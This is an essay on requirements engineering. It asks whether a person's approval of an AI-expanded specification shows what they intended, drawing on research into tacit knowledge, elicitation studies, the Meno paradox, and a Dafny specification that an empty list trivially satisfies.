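# Tacit Knowledge and Human Approval of AI-Rewritten Specifications

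## Approving a specification one could not have written

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do. This is hard because people can rarely say everything they want from a system. For most of the field's history, human analysts drew out the rest in interviews. Now many people instead type a sentence or two into an AI system, which writes a fuller version, fills the gaps with guesses, and presents the result for approval. Because the AI system acts on that approval, it matters in practice how much the approval reveals about what the person wanted.

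A clinic manager might ask a model to "remind patients who tend to miss appointments". The model returns a rule that texts patients 24 hours before an appointment if they have missed two or more visits in the past year. The rule looks sensible, and the manager approves it.

Some of those patients attend a confidential clinic. Staff have always telephoned them because family members may read their texts. Nobody wrote that down, and the manager did not think of it when reading a rule about missed appointments, so a patient gets a text that their mother may read.

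The manager knew the practice, and could have explained it at once if a colleague had asked that morning how the confidential clinic reaches its patients. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) offers a reason the model missed it: needs that nobody has spoken or written down are unlikely to appear in training data, and models answer less accurately where relevant training documents are scarce. A model might still guess at the problem from general material on medical privacy in its training data, but it has no way to look up how one particular reception desk works.

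The manager here is the *principal*, the person whose intent the system should serve and who approves or rejects what the model proposes. A *specification* states what a system should do. The manager's one-line request, the model's rule and a formal document of two hundred pages are all specifications. *Intent* is what the principal wants the specification to achieve, whether or not they can say it. The manager's intent therefore included telephoning the confidential clinic's patients, even though the manager did not think of this while reading. Part of that intent rested on *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses in acting or judging but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The telephone habit is a mild case, since the manager would have mentioned it if asked. An *approval* is the principal's yes to a proposed specification.

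In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes an AI that does what its principal instructs from one that does what its principal intends, and calls the difference the "instruction-intention gap". King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, is the standard warning about the first kind. Here, the gap is between what the manager typed and what the manager wanted. The model wrote its rule to close that gap, and the manager's approval is the only check on whether it did.

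### Rewording and completing

The rule the model returned is a *completion*, a rewriting that adds content the principal did not state. It specifies the channel, the number of missed visits, the period over which to count them and the length of notice, none of which the manager had stated. If the model had returned "Send reminders to patients with a history of missed appointments", the manager would have been approving only a rewording of the request.

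Sets make the difference between a rewording and a completion precise. Let *R* be the set of reminder systems that would satisfy the request, *C* the set that would satisfy the model's version, and *I* the set the manager would accept on full reflection. With a rewording, *C* = *R*. A completion that respects the request makes *C* a proper subset of *R*, because it rules out systems that the request allowed, such as one that telephones everybody three days ahead. The completion matches the manager's intent if everything in *C* is also in *I*. In the clinic example, nothing in *C* is in *I*, because every system that follows the rule texts the confidential patients. The original request was vague, but *R* contained plenty of systems the manager would have been happy with, so the mistake came from the added detail.

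Completions can be hard to spot. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A model that rewrites the request as "keep the first copy of each number" has chosen between two different programs, though it seems only to have tidied the wording.

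The manager also has to check the two kinds of rewriting differently, comparing a rewording with the original sentence but a completion with something that isn't written down.

### The confirmation step in current tools

In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) formalize what happened in the clinic as a stage called *specification alignment*. The user provides a specification, or the system infers one. The user then confirms that the system's interpretation matches their own, refining it until the match is good enough. In their example, a user asks a coding assistant to "Write a TODO app", and the assistant replies that it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML and let users add and delete items. That reply is a completion, because the request named neither a language nor a feature.

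Terry and colleagues separate this stage from agreement on how the system does the work and from the user's assessment of the finished product. They allow confirmation before, during or after the system's action. Acting first can save time when the system's guess is right or easy to edit, but they want the user to be able to confirm beforehand when actions are costly, affect safety or cannot be undone. Texting a confidential patient is such an action, and the clinic did confirm beforehand. The clinic manager met the stated goal of the stage, which is for the user to be "reasonably certain" that the system has understood them.

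The same step is now an ordinary part of programming with *coding agents*, AI systems that read and change a body of code with little supervision. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the plan modes of three such agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agent explores the code and drafts a plan that names the files to change, which the developer can review or revise before implementation. Felder and colleagues point out that the plan amounts to a detailed prompt derived from the user's original request. It has two readers, the agent that will carry it out and the human who checks it.

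Other tools, such as Amazon's programming environment Kiro, turn a request into a series of documents before writing code. In *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh show it turning the prompt "Add a review system for products" into user stories (short statements of who wants what, and why) for viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews. Each story includes acceptance criteria for edge cases. Kiro then uses these requirements to write a technical design, followed by a list of tasks, and the user can approve each stage before the next begins.

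*Feature Specs*, a page of Kiro's documentation, gives this pattern for a requirement: WHEN some condition holds, THE SYSTEM SHALL do something. The page says the pattern is clear and encourages people to think through all the conditions. The clinic's rule fits it easily: when a patient with two or more missed visits in the past year has an appointment in 24 hours, the system shall send a text. That sentence is clear and testable, but it still doesn't mention the confidential clinic.

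Kiro's overview page, *Specs*, also describes a "Quick Spec" that generates all three documents with no approval between them, for features the user understands well.

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all of which first appeared in 2025 or later. Developers write some of these files and agents write others. An agent can draft one in minutes, in conversation with the person who wants the software. The count covers only public code, and a file's presence in a repository doesn't prove that anyone read it before approving it. Still, the count leaves little doubt that written specifications for AI agents have become common.

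### Permission and evidence

An approval does two jobs, and the tools mostly treat them as one.

The first is to give permission. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page for Claude Code, describes a plan mode in which the agent may read files and write a plan. Its edits stay blocked until the user approves, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The approval prompt offers three main answers. One yes lets the agent proceed with few further questions, another yes has the user review each edit, and a no sends the agent back to planning. Both yeses accept the same plan and differ only in how much the agent may do next without asking.

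Felder and colleagues built a similar gate into Waypoint, their tool for reviewing plans, so the agent can start only after the developer explicitly accepts the plan. Within the plan, though, any listed assumption that the developer does not reject counts as accepted. They chose this to spare people a string of confirmations that they would soon click through without reading. That seems reasonable as a rule about permission, but silence about the fourth assumption on a list is very weak evidence of what the developer wants.

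The second function of approval is to serve as evidence, from which someone infers that the completion matches what the principal intended. Permission takes effect when the principal grants it, even if the decision is hasty or later regretted, but the inference drawn from it can be wrong. The clinic manager did authorise the texts, but the inference that they matched what the manager intended was wrong.

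People often have good reasons to give permission without being sure. Some of the developers whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the change later or expected to inspect the result. Approval can therefore be rational and still provide almost no information about intent. The rest of this discussion questions only whether approval is evidence of intent, not whether it is valid as permission.

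Toolmakers treat approvals as evidence. Swaminathan and Singh write that Kiro's generated requirements make the assumptions in a prompt explicit, "so you know Kiro is building what you want". But making an assumption explicit does not guarantee that knowledge. The clinic's rule made the choice of texting explicit, and the manager still did not know what the system would do to the confidential patients. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), which introduces the Spec Kit toolkit, tells developers that their role is to verify as well as to steer, and has them ask "Does the spec capture what you actually want to build?" The question is about intent, and answering yes also lets the work proceed.

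Software testers call whatever determines the correct result an *oracle*. Lahiri argues that a specification has no oracle except the user, because the intent exists only in the user's head, and this is a reason to rely on the user's word. Later checks do not help much. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, warn of software that meets its specification but is wrong for the problem it should solve. Tests derived from the clinic's rule would all pass, confirming that each eligible patient gets a text 24 hours ahead.

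### The argument for trusting an approval

Researchers have argued for the practice more carefully than toolmakers have. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that stakeholders struggle to put their needs into words, partly because some of what they know is tacit. A language model with enough context about a stakeholder may be able to infer what they mean and write it for them. Mircea and colleagues had the model revise for completeness as well as clarity, so it often added to what the stakeholder had written. Only the stakeholder can judge whether the result is right, so they judge it on the spot, which produces "pre-validated" user stories. Mircea and colleagues give the stakeholder the final say on intent but leave factual accuracy and feasibility to later checks.

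Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Principals hold intent that they cannot state.
2. They recognise it when someone puts it to them.
3. So they approve completions that match it and reject completions that do not.
4. So an approval shows that the completion matches.

Strictly speaking, only (1) and (2) are premises, and (3) and (4) are inferences from them. All four still need support, because each can be false even if the ones before it are true.

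Premise 1 depends first on whether people have needs they cannot state, a question requirements engineers have studied for decades. It also assumes that the intent existed before the model offered its version. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, notes that intentions are typically partial and that people fill them in later as needed. The clinic manager may have had no view on whether to require 24 or 48 hours' notice before seeing 24 in the proposed rule. In that case the number had no existing intention to match, and showing the manager the rule may have created an intention rather than revealed one.

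Premise 2 depends on whether people can recognise what they cannot describe. The clinic case is not evidence against this premise, because nobody presented the telephone practice to the manager. The rule covered the confidential patients only as part of "every patient".

Step 3 therefore follows less smoothly from premise 2 than it seems to. Recognition might well lead people to approve a completion that contains what they want. But rejecting one that leaves something out requires a separate ability to notice the omission, or to work out what a general rule will do in a case it does not name. An experiment could test whether people can do this by giving them a model's rewrite of their own request and recording what they accept.

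Step 4 needs both halves of step 3. A manager who would approve nearly any tidy rule about missed appointments would approve all the good ones, but an observer would learn almost nothing from the approval. How much an observer can learn depends on how likely the principal is to approve completions that match, compared with completions that do not. This may change again when the model's own inferences determine what the principal sees. The clinic manager saw one rule, with no alternative and no mention of the patients it would harm.

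## What requirements engineering says about needs people cannot state

The idea that people have knowledge they cannot put into words came to requirements engineering from philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". He could say that he knew how to ride a bicycle, but not how he kept his balance on it. Requirements engineers still quote his later wording, "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

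Polanyi's example in that book was that people can pick out a face they know among a million others, but usually cannot say how. He then described a police technique that draws out some of this knowledge. A witness chooses the best matches from pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and these combine into a fair likeness of someone the witness could not have described. Polanyi thought his point still held, because the witness still cannot say how they match a remembered nose to a picture of one. But the technique is encouraging for anyone trying to find out what a customer wants.

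Zappavigna (2007), in a doctoral thesis on interviewing, objects that the slogan rests on a weak model of language. Zappavigna argues that speakers express much of what they know through grammatical patterns they use unconsciously, and that an interviewer who attends to those patterns can draw this knowledge out. The thesis only pilots such a method, so it remains unclear how much knowledge the method could recover. The argument is still a useful warning against assuming that people cannot state something just because they have not stated it.

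In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge by why they stay unspoken. *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, perhaps because one person is keeping it secret or does not realise that another needs to be told. The clinic's habit of telephoning its confidential patients is an example.

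*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Physicists can write down how a cyclist has to steer to stay upright, but nobody can apply the formula fast enough to ride a bicycle with it. A receptionist at the clinic may hear in the first seconds of a call that a patient will not turn up, but an acoustic description of the patient's voice would not teach a new colleague to recognize this.

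*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living or working in that group. Collins's example is cycling through traffic, which requires a sense of what other road users expect. At the clinic, it might be a sense of how many reminders a patient will see as kind before feeling nagged, which is different for a teenager and for someone recently widowed.

Asking staff to write down what they know therefore covers very different kinds of knowledge. The manager can write down the telephone habit in one line, once something brings it to mind. A specification can require the system to leave certain calls to the receptionist, but it cannot include the receptionist's skill at listening to callers. A limit of three reminders records what staff usually do, but not how they judge when to stop at one.

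### Knowns and unknowns

Requirements engineers needed something they could apply to a particular conversation. Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues supplied it in a book chapter of 2013, and Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, restate it for interviews between a customer and an analyst. They start from a *unit of information*, which can be a desire, an intention, a belief, a fact or a rule, and ask four things about it:

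- Is it *accessible*, so that the person can use it in reasoning, acting or deciding?
- Is it *expressible*, so that the person can convey it in what they say?
- Has the person *articulated* it, that is, actually said it?
- Is it *relevant* to the system or project under discussion?

Accessibility applies to the analyst as well, who may hear the words and still not get the information. Ferrari and colleagues build their definition of tacit knowledge from these parts. Suppose a customer *c* makes a statement *i* to an analyst *a*. The statement conveys *k*, while some related information *h* stays behind. Then *h* is tacit when

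relevant(*h*) ∧ accessible(*c*, *h*) ∧ ¬expressible(*c*, *i*, *h*) ∧ articulated(*c*, *i*, *k*) ∧ ¬accessible(*a*, *i*, *h*)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In the clinic, *i* is the manager's one-line request, *k* is the wish for reminders and *h* is the telephone habit. The manager uses *h* at work, the request does not convey it, and nobody could recover it from the request alone. The definition requires only that *c* cannot convey *h* through *i*. Another sentence might do it easily, which makes this a much weaker notion than Polanyi's balance on a bicycle.

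*Requirements Elicitation* (Sutcliffe and Sawyer, 2013) uses the same four questions to survey the field's techniques. The answers sort information into four classes. Three of the names come from a 2002 press briefing by Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, which did not include the unknown known. The definitions below follow Ferrari and colleagues, with examples from the clinic.

| Class | Definition | At the clinic |
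|---|---|---|
| Known known | Relevant information that passes successfully from customer to analyst | The manager wants reminders for patients who tend to miss appointments |
| Known unknown | Relevant information that the customer has not expressed, but that the analyst knows or suspects the customer has | How many missed visits count as "tend to miss" |
| Unknown known | Relevant information that the customer could in principle express but does not pass on, and whose existence the analyst does not suspect | Staff telephone the confidential clinic's patients |
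| Unknown unknown | Relevant information that neither of them has | A new legal limit on health details in text messages, which neither has heard of |

Analysts can ask about known unknowns because they know something is missing, but they have no cue to ask about unknown knowns. In the clinic example, the model could have asked the manager how many missed visits to count, but nothing in the request suggested asking about the telephone.

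### "I'll know it when I see it"

When customers cannot put their needs into words, an analyst can build something and watch how they react. *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (Boehm, 2000) uses the abbreviation IKIWISI, for "I'll know it when I see it", to describe such customers. Boehm recalls that software projects used to settle their requirements before design, cost estimation or programming began, and that the requirements had to be complete, consistent, traceable and testable. That order does not work for IKIWISI customers, because something has to exist before they can say whether it meets their need.

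The usual remedy is a *prototype*, an early, partial version of a system that people can look at or try. The O'Reilly textbook chapter *Risk reduction through prototyping* opens with an analyst asking a woman called Sharon what the purchasing department needs from a chemical tracking system. Sharon can't describe it but says she will know it when she sees it. According to the chapter, analysts dread hearing this because it suggests that a team will make its best guess at the software, only for users to reply, "Nope, that's not right; try again."

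In this story, each time Sharon says no, the team can rule out a wrong guess. If she explains what is wrong, they also learn something she had not managed to say before. Her yes ends the process, but nothing in the story makes it as reliable as her no.

The maxim is also about seeing or using a system, not reading about one. *tl;dr* (2024), which argues that AI will not devour software engineering, says it is well known that stakeholders often struggle to say what they want from a product "before they use it". A prototype of the clinic's reminder system might list tomorrow's messages, each with a patient's name. The receptionist would see someone from the confidential clinic on the list and stop the message. The written rule covers the same patient, but someone reading "two or more missed visits" has to think of that patient without help. Evidence that prototypes bring out needs therefore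 does not automatically apply to documents, which are what many AI tools ask people to approve.

### What a text can bring out

Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011), in *Unknown knowns*, describe an unknown known as knowledge that a person holds but withholds. The word sounds deliberate, and sometimes the withholding is, but they list four ways it can happen. People may keep knowledge back on purpose, for some advantage they see in doing so. They may do it by accident, not realising that what they know is valuable. They may try to share it and be unable to articulate it. Or they may not realise that they hold it at all. (This is broader than the definition in the table, which covers only what the customer could in principle express.)

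A written specification does little to reveal what people deliberately withhold, because better wording doesn't remove their reason for withholding it. Suppose the clinic double-books its busiest mornings because it expects some patients not to come, and the manager would rather not have this on record. The arrangement would fail if reminders got most of those patients to come. The manager can approve the proposed rule without disclosing the double-booking if the rule doesn't mention it, and has a reason to delete the sentence if it does.

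A written specification helps most when someone has simply forgotten to state a need, provided the specification mentions the subject. If the model had written "text all patients, including those of the confidential clinic", the manager would very probably have remembered the telephone and objected at once.

A text may also help people who have looked for the right words and not found them, much as the police pictures help a witness. The text has to contain those words, and the person has to recognise them. How people can recognise what they could not find is an old puzzle that Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could solve. A text can only help with knowledge that can be put into words, which excludes how a patient sounds when they are not going to come.

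Documents are least effective at eliciting knowledge that people do not realise they hold, because readers do not notice when it is missing. People tend to reveal such knowledge through what they do, so it helps for an analyst to watch them in a situation where they use it, such as a morning at the front desk. A document can still elicit it by getting something plainly wrong, since people often notice when a custom is broken even if they had never thought of it as a custom. But this only works if the analyst happens to make an error that conflicts with the readers' unstated knowledge.

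An approval looks the same in all these cases, whether the manager is hiding the double-booking or has forgotten the telephone.

### Evidence that showing things surfaces needs

Some of the best illustrations come from 34 interviews that Ferrari and colleagues staged with 18 customers. Eleven of the customers were experts in fields such as health care and the history of art, and seven were software engineers. One analyst conducted every interview and identified 232 fragments of speech that had seemed ambiguous. Resolving an ambiguity often revealed something the customer had not said.

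In one case, an art historian wanted a system to help attribute paintings to artists. The art historian knew that many of the necessary photographs existed only on paper, but this had not seemed relevant to the software. The analyst assumed the archives were digital and asked, "In which format do you have the pictures, .jpg, .tiff?" The art historian first checked whether this mattered, then replied that there was no digital archive. The analyst's false assumption had prompted the correction. A wrong completion of a specification can do the same, as long as the mistake is somewhere the customer will notice it.

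When a misreading fits everything the analyst already believes, the analyst gets no signal that anything is wrong. One customer wanted an automatic baby swing that could "change", because novelty in the movement relaxed her daughter. The analyst thought she meant a change in the frequency of the movement and saw nothing odd in that. She had meant a change in direction, which became clear only when she later described sequences of movement in one direction and then another. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that when a misreading goes undetected, the analyst cannot reach the tacit knowledge during the interview unless another ambiguity happens to expose it. Misreadings of this kind are easy to miss in a fluent completion.

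The researchers classified almost every ambiguous fragment as leading to tacit knowledge or to an unknown unknown. Only 9% of the fragments from software engineers, and 4% of those from domain experts, led to neither. These figures are weak evidence because the analyst was one of the researchers, the researchers classified the fragments themselves, and they had no interviews of another type for comparison. They acknowledge this, and call the work a vision paper with numbers that are merely informative.

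Experiments comparing elicitation techniques do not favour showing people things. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed these experiments and found interviews, preferably structured ones, among the most effective methods. Card sorting, in which people arrange cards that the analyst hands them, tended to do worse. The experiments had also found no significant benefit from using intermediate representations, such as models and prototypes, during elicitation. *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Dieste, Lopez and Ramos) added 13 studies to the original 30 and still favoured interviews.

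This does not refute the use of prototypes. The experiments measured things like session length, transcription time and the quantity of information produced, and a session can produce a great deal of information without the one item that the customer would never have volunteered. Most of the experiments did not replicate one another, and many papers left out basic statistics, so Dieste and colleagues had to combine the results by a method close to counting votes.

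Specialists in tacit knowledge, however, are not much more hopeful about prototypes. In a table of techniques, Sutcliffe and Sawyer give prototypes and workshops only "limited potential" for unknown knowns. They do credit prototypes with making conversation less ambiguous, because both sides have something concrete to talk about. To reach unknown knowns in interviews, they suggest open-ended questions. They describe what observation and scenarios offer as "serendipitous discovery", which means it depends on luck. These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, but Sawyer helped to write the framework of knowns and unknowns and so knows it from the inside.

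It is also unclear how often working analysts run into the problem. *Making Tacit Requirements Explicit* (Gacitua, Ma and colleagues, 2010) describes the importance of tacit knowledge as widely acknowledged in the field. Yet *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, found tacit knowledge among the difficulties but notes that none of the earlier studies used for comparison had identified it. This may be because the problem is rarer than the theory suggests, or because practitioners cannot report missed needs that nobody noticed.

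### The maritime surveyors

*Knowns and unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed picture of what people leave out when asked what they need. The researchers worked with DNV, a company whose thousand or so surveyors inspect ships and issue the certificates required to sail in international waters. DNV was replacing the software its surveyors use. The researchers interviewed nine people, including developers, managers and surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours with seven surveyors at work, following them through storage tanks and up crane towers.

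DNV's developers had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, and a designer had turned the results into user stories. Every two or three months, surveyors from that group tried out new functions in video calls while the developers took notes. The developers called this much contact "ground-breaking", and it corrected some of their assumptions, but they still suspected they were missing something. One of them had never been on a tanker and had "no idea what things really look like".

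On board, Sporsem and colleagues found some of what was missing. DNV had added a chat function to save surveyors' discussions of difficult problems for others to learn from. The surveyors used it for simple matters and telephoned each other about the difficult ones, so those discussions were not saved. They also had to record defects during short, unpredictable breaks, for instance while the crew measured the gas in a tank. The application worked, but it took so many taps that they photographed the defect or scribbled a note instead.

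Other discoveries concerned how surveyors work with a ship's crew. A survey goes better when the captain and crew are willing to open hatches and stop maintenance work, and surveyors earn this goodwill over coffee on the bridge. They then plan the day with the crew, looking together at drawings and checklists on the surveyor's screen or on paper. The developers did not know that their software played a part in these negotiations. The surveyors had not told them because they considered the negotiations informal and irrelevant to developers, which is what Sawyer and colleagues call oversight.

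Within minutes of boarding, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for explosive environments, and then found many other defects. When asked why they had decided to check the lights, the surveyor mentioned experience, some clues noticed on the way in, and a "gut feeling". Surveyors had tried to explain this sort of judgement in interviews, but the researchers say they properly understood it only when they watched it happen.

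In interviews the surveyors also simplified and generalised. On the ships they could explain far more, because they had a situation in front of them. Sporsem and colleagues class the constant changes of plan on board as an unknown unknown, since the surveyors were not readily aware of how much their work depended on these changes. But the surveyors clearly knew how to adapt, so one could also call this knowledge they did not realise they held. The boundary between the two classes is therefore less firm than it looks in the table.

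The chat function is the example most relevant to approving a text. A surveyor who read "surveyors can discuss problems with colleagues by chat" would have had little reason to object, because the feature is harmless. Surveyors did use it for small things, and its weakness appeared only when someone had a hard problem, little time and a phone at hand.

The study is limited to one company, which helped fund it, and to an unusually physical profession. The researchers do not trace each missed need back to a particular workshop or test, and nobody gave the surveyors a prototype to try during an inspection. Sporsem and colleagues therefore cannot say how much a better prototype would have revealed without an observer. They do show that 50 experts and months of regular testing missed things that became plain during a few days on board.

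### Whether anyone said that a yes is enough

This work gives good reason to show people candidate formulations. The art historian's reply shows how a wrong guess can draw out a fact that nobody had asked about directly, and prototypes are normally useful because they prompt responses like Sharon's "nope." In both cases the analyst learns from a correction. Did anyone in the field claim that a lack of correction, or an outright yes, validates a document?

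None of the works described here makes that claim. Sawyer and colleagues explain how knowledge fails to get across, and Boehm describes customers who need to see something first. Dieste and colleagues list validation separately from elicitation and compare only elicitation techniques.

Two works count people's word as evidence, though neither relies on it alone. *Identifying tacit knowledge-based requirements* considers requirements that stakeholders attest are necessary but that have no clear source, and suggests that they probably rest on tacit knowledge. It then presents a tool that searches interview transcripts and observation reports for where these requirements came from. Sporsem and colleagues checked the validity of their findings by presenting them to surveyors and managers, who largely confirmed them, but the findings already rested on 80 hours of observation.

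Ferrari and colleagues also describe a physician who agreed to a goal for a system and later revised it. The physician wanted software to identify diseases from skin symptoms, explaining that general practitioners were sending too many patients to dermatologists unnecessarily. The analyst and the physician explicitly agreed that the system should address this. Later, while giving examples, the physician mentioned patients who had received an antihistamine when they needed an antibiotic. The analyst pointed out that these were wrong diagnoses, not unnecessary referrals. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician decided that the main objective was to help general practitioners recognise when a condition could be severe, not to reduce visits. The physician had agreed to a plain statement about their own field and discovered it was wrong only when an example did not fit it.

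## Whether people can recognise what they cannot describe

The physician who agreed to the wrong goal eventually recognised the mistake, but only when an example revealed it. The argument for trusting approvals requires more than this, because its second premise is that people recognise what they want when someone describes it to them, even if they could not have described it first. An old argument holds that such recognition is impossible.

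In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates and Meno, a visitor to Athens, try to say what virtue is, and every attempt fails. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he does not know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma that people have no need to search for what they know, and cannot search for what they do not know, because they do not know what to search for.

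Meno's puzzle conflicts with everybody's belief that people learn things, so the argument has presumably gone wrong somewhere, though philosophers disagree about where. Petrie (1981), in *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning*, points out that the puzzle is not strictly a logical paradox, which would be a statement that leads to a contradiction whether one accepts or denies it.

### Polanyi's answer

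Polanyi thought the mistake was to assume that people can put everything they know into words. His argument in *The Tacit Dimension* runs roughly like this:

1. Research starts from a problem, and to see a problem is to sense that some scattered facts hang together in a way nobody has yet worked out.
2. If people could clearly state everything they knew, a researcher would either have the answer already, and so have no problem, or have no idea of it, and so have nothing to look for.
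3. Yet people do see good problems, and solve them.
4. So they must know something about the answer that they cannot yet state.

To explain how such foreknowledge guides people, Polanyi relied on the feeling that things are beginning to fit. In *Contact with Reality*, Meek (2017) quotes his solution, that a "gradient of deepening coherence" shows people where to start, which way to turn and when they may stop. A small, familiar example is having a name on the tip of the tongue, when people can reject several wrong names while still unable to produce the right one.

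In *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974), Bradie objects that Polanyi's version of the puzzle "can be easily subverted" without any appeal to tacit knowing. The riddle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a small boat illustrates how this might be done. According to an essay in Epoché Magazine (2022), the riddle's terms are so tight that a reader would recognise even a fragment of an attempted solution on a scrap of paper. Someone who has not solved the riddle can still state every condition that a solution must meet. Step 2 does not allow for this possibility, which involves no tacit knowledge.

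Plato may have had another solution to Meno's paradox. Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, argues that its key is the difference between knowledge and mere true belief. On this view, a person can look for something using true beliefs about it, without yet knowing what it is.

These replies make Polanyi's step from (3) to (4) look too quick, but they are less useful to someone defending approvals. The riddle is easy to check because all its conditions are stated. If everybody on the farm knew never to leave the fox with the chicken, but nobody had mentioned it, a stranger's plan could meet every stated condition and still lose the chicken. As for true beliefs, a person who relies on a false belief usually cannot tell that it is false.

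Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, defends Polanyi's concept but thinks the *Meno* is poor evidence for it. In the dialogue, Socrates questions an enslaved boy with no training in geometry until the boy works out how to double the area of a square. Socrates takes this to show that the boy had the knowledge in him all along. Malik replies that the boy started with a wrong answer and gave no hint of the right one, so his knowledge would have been "hidden simply too well". Malik thinks tacit knowing always shows itself somehow, and that musicians and other experts who do well what they cannot explain are better evidence for it.

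That suggests testing whether principals have tacit knowledge of what they want by looking for something they do, or judge correctly, because of it. The clinic manager easily passes this test in the telephone case, since the staff ring those patients every week.

### Possible, but how reliable?

Experiments also support the idea that people can recognise what they cannot describe. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) describes one in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not say which ones they were. The psychologist Eriksen challenged the result in 1956 but had confirmed it by 1960.

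Recognition is still not dependable, as Polanyi acknowledged. He called scientific intuition "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right". In a remark that Meek quotes, he added that frequent failure does not discredit intuition, because a method of guessing 10% better than average at roulette would be worth millions.

The arithmetic supports his claim. A European roulette wheel has 37 numbers, and a winning bet on one of them returns 36 times the stake. A gambler who picked the right number 10% more often than chance would win about 3% of the time and make a profit of about 7% on the money staked. The method would be worth millions, even though about 97 of every 100 guesses would be wrong. A scientist can accept those odds because a bad guess wastes some time and the next one may be better. Someone who treats a single approval as proof of intent is relying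 on one guess being right.

Jha quotes a related question from the philosopher Grünbaum, who asked how, on Polanyi's account, one can distinguish a genuine discovery from "a plausible and cherished but abortive speculation". A feeling that everything fits can come with either. Part of Polanyi's reply was that scientists start from knowledge their whole community shares. This shared knowledge may well keep their hunches in check, but the clinic manager and the model do not share the one piece of knowledge that matters.

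### Judging a case and judging a rule

In most of Polanyi's examples, the person recognising something also has the thing itself, or a picture of it, to look at. A doctor recognises a disease at the bedside, a taxonomist recognises an insect, and a trained observer makes out the shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

Polanyi wrote in 1962 that any description we can give of a person will usually fit millions of others, though we could tell that person from all of them at a glance. So a woman who would never mistake a stranger for her brother might agree to a description of her brother that fits the stranger just as well. Even a photograph may not be enough to recognise someone by. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of Gold, his suspected accomplice, Fuchs hesitated. He recognised Gold only when they showed him a film of Gold walking about.

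People use tacit knowledge mainly to judge particular cases, such as one patient or one call. A completion, however, is a general statement in words. To judge it, the principal has to think of cases it covers and decide whether it treats them properly. A principal who would judge every case correctly can still fail to think of the relevant ones.

Even a principal who never misjudges a case will catch a rule's fault only if the cases they think of while reading it include one the rule gets wrong. Suppose 2% of the patients due a reminder attend the confidential clinic, and the manager thinks of five of the patients due a reminder, at random, while reading the rule. The chance that none of the five attends the clinic is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. So a manager who would object at once to texting any patient of that clinic would still approve the rule about nine times out of ten.

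The numbers are invented, and nobody thinks of patients at random. The manager will do worse than this if ordinary patients come to mind first, and much better if somebody's mother read a message last month and complained.

Meno's puzzle is closer to approving a specification than Polanyi's example of recognising faces is. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, argues that the puzzle concerns definitions, and that Meno is claiming people can neither propose nor recognise them. Like a specification, a definition is a general statement, and the dialogue shows how one can go wrong. Meno suggests that virtue is the ability to rule over people. Socrates asks whether this is also virtue in a child or a slave, and Meno immediately agrees that it is not. He could easily judge these cases, but he hadn't thought of them when he offered the definition.

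Polanyi might have objected to such a sharp line between cases and statements. He held that all understanding is tacit, including the understanding of a sentence, because no sentence can spell out how it applies to the world. That seems right, but it makes the problem with approvals worse. He gives the example of someone who has learned a driving manual by heart but has never seen a car. They would still have to drive to find out what the sentences mean in practice, and they would probably discover any bad advice in the manual only then.

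### The specification that an empty list satisfied

The clinic example is made up, but Lahiri gives a real one in which the reviewers were experts and the intent was extremely simple.

The task was to find the common elements of two lists. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the answer is 2, 3. The language model GPT-4 wrote a formal specification of this task in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a program against a precise statement of what it should do. Its two clauses required everything in the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong".

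Call the two lists *a* and *b*. The first clause says, for every *x*:

*x* is in the result ⇒ *x* is in *a* and *x* is in *b*

The arrow means "if … then", and it runs one way only. The clause requires every item in the result to be in both lists, but it does not require every item that appears in both lists to be in the result. An empty result would therefore satisfy it.

An empty list therefore satisfies the specification, because it has no items that could be missing from either list or appear twice. A computer could prove that a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

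The correction is to make the arrow run both ways:

*x* is in the result ⇔ *x* is in *a* and *x* is in *b*

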